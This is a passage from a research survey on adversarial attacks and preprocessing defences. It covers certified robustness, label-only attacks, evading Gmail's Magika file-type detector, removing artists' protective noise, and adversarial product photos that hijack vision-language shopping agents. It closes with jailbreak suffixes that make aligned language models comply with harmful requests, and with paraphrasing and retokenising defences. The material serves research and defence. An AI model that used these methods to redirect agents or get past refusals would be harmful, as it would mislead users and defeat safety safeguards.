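At high noise levels, the diffusion model sometimes turns the picture into something else, and no classifier can then recover the right label. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images, leaving out those it no longer recognised as the original class. They changed only 1% of its parameters, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 rose from 29.5% to 39.4%.

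Even when the denoised image shows the right object, it contains an error proportional to the difference between the true noise and the model's estimate. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that made this error as harmful as possible and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both methods lose the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged, although fine-tuning takes little computation compared with training from scratch.

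Sun and colleagues tried to choose the noise level σ separately for each image. An attacker might alter an image so that the system picks a different σ, so they used a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certified that choice as well. The final certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the choice of σ and for the classification. They also checked their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

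They report ImageNet results 9% to 17% better, in relative terms, than an earlier method with variable noise. But their table shows that a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. At 1.0, for example, it achieved 52.4%, compared with 48.0% for their method. Variable noise did better only at 2.0, where the fixed σ can't certify anything.

Lei and colleagues dropped the separate denoiser and trained one network to recognise noisy images directly, using the noise levels of a diffusion model. The table compares this network with Carlini and colleagues' method, as tested by Lei and colleagues. The times are for certifying one ImageNet photograph, with both methods run on the same type of processor.

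| Method | Noisy copies | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues' method, smaller classifier | 10,000 | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% | 3 min 52 s |
| Lei and colleagues, standard network | 10,000 | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% | 6 s |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper network | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 1 min 41 s |

This is a large gain in speed, but the deeper network's 64.0% at a radius of 0.5 is below the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues reached in 2022 with a larger classifier. Differences in classifier size make it hard to say how much the methods have improved. For example, *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported 53.0% at a radius of 1.5, while Lei and colleagues got at most 28.2% from the same method with their smaller classifier.

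### Cutting the cost

Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). Much recent work therefore focuses on reducing this computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method 9 to 12 times faster than those based on diffusion models, though its certified accuracy on ImageNet is lower.

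*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the distribution of votes, then uses a set of test images to work out how far to trust those predictions. Guarantees calibrated this way generally hold on average over images like those in the test set. An attacker chooses which images to send, so a service that relied on a radius based on these predictions would have weaker protection than one that counted the votes.

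## Attackers who do not know the preprocessing

A robustness certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows, but a system without one may still gain some protection from what the attacker doesn't know. An online service usually returns only a label, and its users can't see how it resizes or compresses their images before classifying them. An attacker can send it images and learn from the labels, or make adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on them also fooling the service.

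### Attacks that see only labels

A decision-based attack needs nothing but the system's labels. The attacker starts from an image that already has a different label, moves it towards the original until the label is about to change back, and then follows the decision boundary to get closer still. To find out which way the boundary runs, HopSkipJump, one of the strongest of these attacks, sends B slightly altered copies of the current image x and estimates the gradient as

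(1/B) · Σ φ(x + α·u_b) · u_b

Each u_b is a random direction, α is a small step, and φ is +1 if the copy gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the right one.

Preprocessing interferes with this because it maps many inputs to the same output. For example, a copy with each pixel changed by 1 or 2 on the 0–255 scale is almost the same as the original after 4-bit rounding. If all the copies round to the same image, the attacker learns nothing from the B queries.

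Cropping and resizing waste an attacker's effort differently, because part of every perturbation falls on pixels that never reach the classifier. A crop from 256×256 to 224×224 discards 23% of the pixels, so a perturbation spread evenly over the whole image has an L2 norm 14% larger than it needs to be. The simplest way to shrink a 1024×1024 photograph to 224×224 keeps only one pixel in 21, which makes the norm 4.6 times as large as it needs to be.

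Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured the waste on an ImageNet classifier in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. They tuned each attack separately for each kind of preprocessing. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations that untargeted HopSkipJump attacks found.

| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker allows for it |
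|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| 4-bit rounding | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Hyperprior (learned codec) | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels, made the perturbation seven times as large. In tests with resizing and JPEG, the perturbations stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, and attackers who ignored the preprocessing never got them as small as attackers who allowed for it.

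However, the resizing figures exaggerate the protection. An L2 norm of 3.6 on a 224×224 image and one of 16.5 on a 1024×1024 image both mean an average change of about 2.4 per value on the 0–255 scale. The larger image has more pixels to change, and a person might see little difference. Rounding and JPEG don't change the size of the image, so a larger norm there means stronger changes.

### Allowing for the preprocessing

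An attacker who knows how the system crops or resizes images can bypass that step. They shrink the image to the classifier's input size before the attack, so the system has nothing to crop or resize. Once the attack succeeds on the small image, they calculate the closest full-size image that shrinks to it.

Rounding and JPEG need another method because their output can take only certain values. The attacker applies the same rounding or compression to each altered copy and estimates the gradient using only the change that remains afterwards. They then pass the estimate back through a smooth approximation of the preprocessing, much as in BPDA.

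With this method, 4-bit rounding and JPEG compression made the system easier to attack. The attack succeeded with perturbations of 3.1 and 1.5 respectively, compared with 3.6 for the classifier alone. Both steps enlarge some small changes, which an informed attacker can presumably exploit.

Sitawarin and colleagues say their attacks become as effective as attacks on the model alone, which is true for the simplest steps in the table but not for the learned codec or for several steps in a row. For a targeted attack on a system that resized, cropped and then compressed images with JPEG, accounting for all three steps reduced the perturbation from 283 to 154, compared with 19 for the classifier alone. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, an earlier paper on the same problem, reports that most defences of the scaling step fail against a query attack that takes scaling into account.

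### Finding out what the system does

An attacker who sees only a model's output labels can identify common preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues first use about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different labels. These images are so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change will push both to the same side.

The attacker might then guess that the system crops images to 224×224 and change only pixels that such a crop would remove. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same two images as before, so the labels stay the same. If it is wrong, the changes reach the classifier and at least one label will probably flip. The attacker repeats the test until the chance of a false match is below 1%.

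In tests on models hosted by Hugging Face, a public repository, identifying the preprocessing took an average of 52 queries for a crop, 70 for a JPEG quality between 50 and 100, and 632 for resizing to any size between 200 and 800 pixels. Resizing took only 49 queries when the attacker tried just the common sizes. Since the attack itself may take 10,000 queries per image, even the longest search adds only about 6% to the number of queries for the first image, and later images need no search.

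The method works only if the attacker's list of guesses includes the preprocessing the system uses. The system must also process the same image the same way each time, and Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a little random noise to the input hindered every existing decision-based attack.

Some queries are also riskier for the attacker than others. Debenedetti and colleagues (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a service which looks for harmful content may slow down or suspend an account that keeps sending it. Decision-based attacks send many such images because they work at the boundary between what the service accepts and what it flags. An attack that needs few queries in total may therefore still send enough flagged images to have its account slowed down or suspended.

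### Magika: hiding which bytes the model reads

Attackers can avoid querying the target model by crafting adversarial examples on another model, but unknown preprocessing weakens these transfer attacks too. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that transferred examples were less effective when the target model resized and cropped images as usual, a step many earlier tests left out.

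Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tried to use this effect to protect Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail uses Magika to send each attachment to the malware scanner for its type, so an attacker who disguises a file's type may get it sent to the wrong scanner. Magika reads only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of each file.

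Google had published the version of the Magika network that Gmail was using, which made a white-box attack possible. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files, or 13 bytes if the altered files also had to keep working. With Google's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their accounts, and it arrived.

They then looked for a private version of Magika that would resist attacks developed against the public one. Retraining the same network from a different random start reduced the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes from 90% to 35%. But the attacker can also retrain the network several times and look for changes that fool all the copies at once, and the success rate rose with the number of copies.

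Next, the researchers moved each of the three segments of bytes that the private model reads by up to a few hundred bytes, varied their lengths and kept the positions secret. Examples made with a single substitute model then transferred much less often. When the attacker trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each with randomly chosen positions, the success rate rose above 90% again. An attacker who could also send test files first narrowed down the likely positions and then needed fewer substitutes.

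A third attempt was to train the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. This failed in the same way, because an attacker can train substitutes with the same method.

### A secret with too many possible values

The defence that worked best scrambles the bytes with a secret key. It applies one round of AES, a standard cipher, to each 16-byte block, and the classifier learns to recognise file types from the result. The full cipher would leave almost no pattern to learn, because changing one bit would alter an entire block unpredictably. Even a few rounds lowered accuracy considerably, but one round had little effect on accuracy and took less than a microsecond per file.

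An attacker who trained 512 substitutes with different keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has since put this version into Gmail.

Meng and Chen had hoped for a similar effect from MagNet's random choice of autoencoder, but Carlini and Wagner defeated that with 32 autoencoders of their own. The difference is probably that MagNet's autoencoders all had to return nearly the same picture to the same classifier, whereas two AES keys give the classifier entirely different inputs. However, the defender has to train a new classifier for each key. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the method works because file types differ so much, and they don't know whether it would work for harder tasks. With photographs, the preprocessing might well remove too much for a classifier to recognise them.

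Crop sizes, JPEG settings and Magika's hidden positions are poor secrets by Carlini and colleagues' standard, because an attacker can learn them, or at least narrow them down, by querying the model. An AES key has too many possible values to try one by one, but a single round of AES is not secure encryption. The 20% figure covers only transfer attacks, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who query the protected model directly do better and that a white-box attacker could still succeed.

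They don't claim to have solved the problem. Their aim was to make attacks difficult enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences. They admit that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of that difficulty, because someone who writes malware can often change thousands of bytes without affecting what it does. A better measure is the number of networks the attacker has to train, which is in the hundreds or thousands. That is a lot of work for a single message, but little per message for someone who plans to send millions, because the same substitutes work for every file.

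### Protective noise on artworks

Some artists use adversarial perturbations to protect their style from imitation. Anyone with a few of an artist's pictures can fine-tune an image generator to imitate the artist's style. Tools such as Glaze and Mist add faint noise to a picture before the artist publishes it, so that a generator trained on it learns the wrong style. A person who wants to copy the style (the forger) purifies the picture to remove the noise.

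The forger has the advantage of moving last. Google could replace the classifier when it learned of the attack on Magika, but an artist can't replace the noise in a picture that someone has already downloaded. Even if the artist uploads a new version, an internet archive may still have the old one. The noise must therefore work against every purifier and training method a forger might choose, including ones that don't exist yet.

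In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures. They then showed people pairs of generated images, one from this model and one from a model trained on unprotected pictures, and asked which was better in quality or closer to the artist's style. People would choose the first model's image 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and close to 0% of the time if it worked perfectly.

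The most effective way to remove the noise was to add random noise and then run a standard program for enlarging images. Its developers had trained the program on noisy pictures, so it removes noise as it enlarges. With this method, the median score was about 40% or higher for all three tools. Glaze's developers had tested a similar method that used JPEG compression instead of random noise, and found that Glaze resisted it. Hönig and colleagues found that the enlarging program magnified JPEG's blemishes rather than removing them.

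Glaze partly failed even when nobody tried to remove its noise. People preferred the images generated from protected pictures 30% of the time, whereas the developers' evaluation implied at most 10%. The main difference between the two evaluations was that Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned the generator with another common program. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) similarly points out that users may unintentionally get past a photograph's protection against AI editing by using a different editor from the one the protection's designers had in mind.

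The judges were crowd workers, because most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part. The results also varied a good deal between artists, and an artist cannot check in advance how well a tool will work for their style.

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Glaze's developers (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had criticised IMPRESS, an earlier purification method, for having little effect for artists who were not already famous. The criticism doesn't apply to the newer method, which scored 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones. After Hönig and colleagues told them of the attack, the developers released Glaze 2.1. They say that it protects better than earlier versions, but that the attack's effect still varies between styles and artists. The update does not improve protection for pictures that artists had already published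 with the older noise.

### Noise aimed at the purifier

To design noise that survives purification, the artist's tool could in principle run the purifier and the fine-tuning together and optimise the noise against both. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found this impractical in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*. Tracking gradients through just five denoising steps took up to 25 gigabytes of memory, and the purifier's randomness changed the image much more than the protective noise did.

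Their method, AntiPure, attacks the purifier instead and makes it damage the picture. One part of the loss function increases the fine detail in the purifier's estimate of the clean image. The other makes the purifier predict nearly the same noise at every time step, so that it removes the wrong amount. Purification leaves broad shapes almost unchanged, so the damage is limited to texture.

The researchers tested AntiPure on photographs of faces, with an L∞ budget equivalent to 8 on the 0–255 scale. They purified the protected photographs, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them and generated new pictures of the same people. The table compares AntiPure with Anti-DreamBooth on one dataset. "Likeness" is how closely the generated faces match the real person, and "defects" is an automatic score for poor image quality. Good protection means low likeness and a high defects score.

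| Purification steps | Likeness, Anti-DreamBooth | Likeness, AntiPure | Defects, Anti-DreamBooth | Defects, AntiPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 33 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 27 | 45 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 29 | 48 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 30 | 48 |

More purification made AntiPure more effective and Anti-DreamBooth somewhat less effective. But without any protection or purification, likeness was 0.69 and the defect score 16, so AntiPure mostly spoils the picture and does little to stop the generator from learning the person's face. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider the noise useful because it leaves blemishes that reveal a fake.

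AntiPure also assumes that the protector has the forger's purifier. In a test described as black-box, the researchers switched to another version of Stable Diffusion for fine-tuning, and AntiPure still worked. The main uncertainty is whether the noise works against a different purifier, and this test provides little evidence about that because the noise depends on the purifier, not the generator. Adversarial examples made for one diffusion purifier often fool others, so the noise might carry over to some extent, but a forger can try several purifiers and keep the cleanest result.

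The range of purifiers keeps growing. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, gave protected images to general-purpose image generators with an instruction such as "Denoise the image". They tested six protection schemes, including Mist but not AntiPure. When they trained a generator on Mist-protected paintings by Van Gogh, an automatic classifier ranked Van Gogh in its top three predictions for only 1.3% of the generated images. When they first cleaned the paintings with FLUX, an openly available model, the figure was 74.6%.

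Pleimling and colleagues also tested a protector who knew exactly which model the forger would use to remove the protection. They added that model to UnGANable, a tool that protects photographs of faces, and ran it after every step of the search for protective noise. The search stopped improving after four steps, and only 17% of the 17 test images kept their protection. This was one simple way to account for the forger's model, and a better search might do more, but an artist would not normally know which model to prepare for.

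## Web agents, edge devices and audio

A web agent reads screenshots of web pages and clicks or types on a user's behalf. It usually uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Strangers supply many of the images in these screenshots, so a seller on a shopping site can attack the agent just by uploading an altered product photo.

### A seller who alters a product photo

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, tested an attack on shopping agents in a mock shop that shows five products at a time. A malicious seller controls one photo and can change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, without knowing where on the page the photo will appear or which rival products will surround it. The changes make the model concentrate on that photo when it chooses. Across four openly available models, the attack raised the share of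 trials in which the agent chose the seller's product from 20.7% to 83.7%. The seller needs the parameters of the agent's model, or of the open model it was adapted from. The same images had almost no effect on two closed models from Google and OpenAI.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) describes a related attack in which altered images made shopping agents ignore the user's price limit about 80% of the time.

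Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, optimised their images over many arrangements of a page and counted only attacks that led to the intended browser action. With a budget of 16, they succeeded 91.9% of the time. They then filtered every product image on the page, while the attacker remained static:

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
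|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Random noise of up to 8 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise of up to 16 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Only the strongest noise stopped more than half of the attacks, and it made the agent wrong on about two in five ordinary tasks.

JPEG did much better against Seip and Hein's attack, which had half the budget. On one model, JPEG cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, close to the 20% expected by chance with five products. When they included JPEG in the attack's optimisation, the rate rose to 53.3%. They noted that nobody had tested diffusion purification on such agents, and expected it to be too slow.

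### Why a web page is harder to purify than a photograph

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Their shop page, which measures 960×540 pixels, names the product to buy and shows five cards, each with a product number, price, rating and 176×176-pixel photo. The agent's only decision is which product number to choose.

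The diffusion model in Lin and colleagues' purifiers works on 256×256-pixel images. Purifiers designed for classifiers often shrink the input to that size, which does little harm to a photograph of one large object. Shrinking the shop page this way would leave each product photo about 47 pixels wide and 83 high. Lin and colleagues therefore also cut the page into overlapping 256×256 tiles, purified each tile at full resolution and blended the edges.

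The comparison covered three recent purifiers. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the areas where the model's vision network responds most strongly. SSNI estimates a suitable amount of noise for each input, and DiffCAP adds noise until the model's internal representation of the image settles. It also included purifiers with a fixed noise level, JPEG compression, rounding and plain Gaussian noise.

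Without a defence, the agent chose correctly on 93% of 200 clean shop pages. Divide-and-Conquer lowered this accuracy by 16.5 percentage points when it shrank the page and by 3.0 points when it used tiles. The difference was larger on 250 questions about text in photographs, where shrinking reduced accuracy by 35.7 points (95% interval 29.5 to 42.0) and tiles reduced it by 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6).

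The 4.0-point figure comes from purifying each photograph 20 times and taking a vote. Over four single purifications, accuracy averaged 10.8 points below the undefended level. At 1.41 seconds per run, 20 runs take about 28 seconds in sequence. A shop page needed four runs of about a second each. Seip and Hein's worry about delay therefore seems justified for text, but less so for choosing a product.

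Purifying only part of the page would not preserve accuracy while still defending against the attack, because the agent's decision depends almost entirely on one photo. When Lin and colleagues blanked out the photo of the requested product, accuracy fell to 21%, where guessing would give 20%. Purifying only the product photos reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page. Purifying everything else barely reduced accuracy, but it would leave the attacker's photo untouched.

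### Static attacks on shop pages

On the shop pages, the static attacker, whom Lin and colleagues call "grey-box", could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64 on the 0–255 scale. Such changes are visible, but two annotators could still identify the products. The researchers chose this limit because a seller's changes must survive the processing websites apply to uploaded photos.

The evaluation used eight perturbations for each of 60 pages. Five were smooth patterns, and the other three were optimised to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. Each defence was scored on the perturbation that harmed it most. With no defence, at least one of the eight perturbations worked on 43 of the 60 pages.

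The Divide-and-Conquer purifier, using tiles and four denoising steps, kept 87.5% accuracy. Among the simple filters that reduced clean accuracy no more than the purifier did, JPEG at quality 60 did best, with 40.0%. On 273 new pages, the purifier kept 83.2% accuracy and the best simple filter kept 44.0%.

This comparison favours the purifier because the attacker had prepared for the other defences, noise and JPEG at qualities between 60 and 95, but not for diffusion. JPEG at quality 10, far outside that range, kept 68.3%, though it lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points. On the same pages, JPEG and blur kept 95% or more against Seip and Hein's perturbations, which were fainter and had not been prepared for defences. How well a simple filter does against a "static" attacker depends a good deal on whether the attacker trained against something similar.

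The more elaborate parts of the purifiers contributed little. Removing Divide-and-Conquer's map of important areas lowered its accuracy by 3.3 points, but the interval for that drop includes zero. SSNI kept 56.7%, whereas a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly changed when the researchers added a smooth perturbation to a photo, apparently because smooth perturbations look like ordinary image content.

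### Attacking through the purifier

The adaptive attacker knew the defence and the exact page. The attack started from the best static perturbation and ran 60 more steps through the defence, using BPDA for JPEG, exact gradients for the diffusion purifiers and two random draws per step for any randomised defence. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 95% intervals for the adaptive results.

| Defence | Pages | Static | Adaptive |
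|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 (1.7–16.7) |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16 | 60 | 39.6 | 12.1 (5.0–20.0) |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0 | 50.8 (38.3–63.3) |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 60 | 87.5 | 57.5 (45.0–70.0) |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 60 | 89.2 | 80.8 (70.8–90.0) |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0 | 30.0 (10.0–50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0 | 10.0 (0.0–25.0) |

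The attack removed most of what JPEG and noise had preserved. Divide-and-Conquer lost 30 points but still did far better than either, and the gap is much too large to be due to the small sample.

Lin and colleagues describe the diffusion purifiers' accuracy figures under adaptive attack as upper bounds, and the true values are probably lower. Their attack used 60 steps with two draws each, or 120 gradients per perturbation, while Lee and Kim used 4,000 against DiffPure on CIFAR-10. When Lin and colleagues extended the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy fell by another 15 points for the purifier with a fixed noise level and 2.5 for Divide-and-Conquer. Both purifiers started that check at 95% or above, well over their scores in the table, so the check probably covered only part of the full attack.

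In another check, on ten pages, the two purifiers kept 30% and 35% accuracy at a budget of 128, half the full range of pixel values. An attack with a budget that large should nearly always succeed, so this comes close to one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. Lin and colleagues report neither check for the version with more noise, although it has the most impressive result in the table.

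A real seller, however, would not know which products would appear beside the altered photo. A perturbation that had to work on many pages might do worse against the purifier than one made for a single page, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Edge devices: making a model unsure

Some systems run a small model on a phone or sensor (an edge device) and send only difficult images to a larger model in the cloud. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacks the step that decides which images to send. In its main example, the device subtracts the second-highest class probability from the highest and sends the image to the cloud if the difference is below 0.72. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, for instance, differ by 0.65, so the device sends the image.

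The attacker doesn't need a wrong label, only a small difference m between the two probabilities. Projected gradient descent therefore minimises

max(m − 0.72 + 0.02, 0)

which reaches zero once m is 0.70 or less. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images (small photographs in 100 classes), a budget of 8 raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. Even a budget of 1 had almost the same effect.

The extra work can slow the service for everyone. The cloud model took 27.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for the small one. In a simulation with half of the clients sending altered images, the slowest 1% of ordinary users' cloud requests took at least 1,737 milliseconds, up from 166, although the clients sent no more images than before. The size of the slowdown depends on how close the service already is to capacity.

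Gu and colleagues tried twelve preprocessing settings: JPEG at three qualities, rounding to three bit depths, three levels of Gaussian noise, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and rounding combined with a median filter. JPEG at quality 50 did best against a static attacker, but 85.6% of the attacked images still went to the cloud. Under adaptive attacks using BPDA or EOT, the share was at least 99.8% for every setting.

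Filters probably work poorly against this attack even when the attacker doesn't adapt to them. In ordinary classification, a filter can help by disrupting a delicate perturbation. Here, any disruption also tends to lower the small model's confidence, which is what the attacker wants. On clean images, the strongest settings lowered the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 points and raised the share of images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points, so the defence adds to the cloud's load.

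Gu and colleagues prefer to limit how much cloud work each client can cause, and how much all unidentified clients can cause together. In a simulated attack from many false identities, these limits cut the delay for the slowest 1% from 1,738 to 85 milliseconds. But they also blocked 52.1% of the legitimate cloud requests from unidentified clients, who had to accept the small model's answer.

### Audio: from voice commands to fake voices

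In their paper on feature squeezing, Xu and colleagues cited earlier work in which lowering an audio recording's sampling rate helped against hidden voice commands, sounds that a speech recogniser interprets as instructions but a person hears as noise. Downsampling removes the highest frequencies, and ordinary speech remains intelligible without them.

In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) included downsampling among nine existing defences for a different task, deepfake detection. The detector must tell synthetic speech from genuine recordings, and the attacker slightly alters a synthetic recording so that it passes as genuine. Purification is risky here because it may remove the faint traces of synthesis that the detector relies on, along with the perturbation.

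The DGAP defence turns a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and purifies it lightly with a diffusion model. If the detector's score for "genuine" drops by more than a set amount, DGAP goes back to the original recording and purifies it much more strongly. Otherwise it passes the original on unchanged. Feature squeezing likewise compares scores before and after a light filter.

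The table gives equal error rates in per cent for two detectors, AASIST and RawGAT-ST. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fake recordings as often as it rejects genuine ones, so lower is better and guessing gives 50%. All attacks have the same L∞ budget.

| Defence | AASIST, static | AASIST, adaptive | RawGAT-ST, static | RawGAT-ST, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
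| None | 61.92 | 64.17 | 21.04 | 23.33 |
| Rounding | 4.08 | 16.67 | 9.16 | 20.00 |
| Downsampling | 12.75 | 25.00 | 20.36 | 21.67 |
| Band-pass filter | 8.75 | 23.33 | 11.71 | 14.17 |
| DiffPure | 9.17 | 26.67 | 9.25 | 14.17 |
| DGAP | 4.25 | 25.00 | 4.33 | 13.33 |

The adaptive attack raised error rates for every defence. DGAP flagged more than 90% of static adversarial recordings but only about a third of adaptive ones, because the adaptive attack kept the change in score just below the threshold. Plain rounding did better than either diffusion method against the adaptive attack on AASIST.

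The adaptive test was small because every attack step had to run the purifier several times. Kayhan and Yan used 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, compared with 600 of each in the static test. DGAP's lead over DiffPure on RawGAT-ST therefore amounts to one recording in 120. The adaptive test also omitted WavePurifier, another diffusion defence, and the third detector from the static tests, which had been the hardest to defend.

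Kayhan and Yan also limited the attack to 20 steps, with eight random draws per step. The static attack on RawGAT-ST had needed 100 steps to succeed on 73% of recordings, so the adaptive attack on that detector was probably much weaker than it could have been. The adaptive attack also replaced the purifier's gradient with the identity function, a shortcut that had made attacks on DiffPure much weaker than those with better gradients. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or draws might raise the error rates further.

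### Paraphrasing and retokenising prompts

A language model that normally refuses a harmful request may comply when an attacker adds a string of apparent gibberish found by an automatic search. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two ways of altering the prompt before it reaches the model.

The first defence uses another language model, in this case ChatGPT, to paraphrase the prompt. Like MagNet's reformer, it should preserve the ordinary content but not the attacker's string. On the model Vicuna, paraphrasing reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without the string. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% without the string. Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without the string, so paraphrasing could do little there.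 Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by about 10% to 15%.

Retokenising is closer to squeezing. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and the attacker's string may depend on a particular token sequence. The defence randomly splits some tokens into smaller ones, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing", without changing the text. At the best setting, it reduced the attack's success from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. But it also raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that had no attack string from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the model's safety training had covered only normally tokenised text.

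Jain and colleagues also looked at adaptive attackers. With full access to a paraphrasing model, they found a prompt that made it return a chosen ten-token adversarial string word for word, so a white-box attacker could probably get past paraphrasing. They attacked retokenising with a string of single characters separated by spaces, which leaves nothing to split, but on Vicuna and Guanaco this was no more effective than the original attack.

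"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" concluded that preprocessing had worked better for text than for images, mainly because searching over words is much harder than following a gradient over pixels. It left open whether better search methods would change this. Later adaptive attacks, using stronger searches and sometimes human attackers, have broken most of the language-model defences they were tested on.
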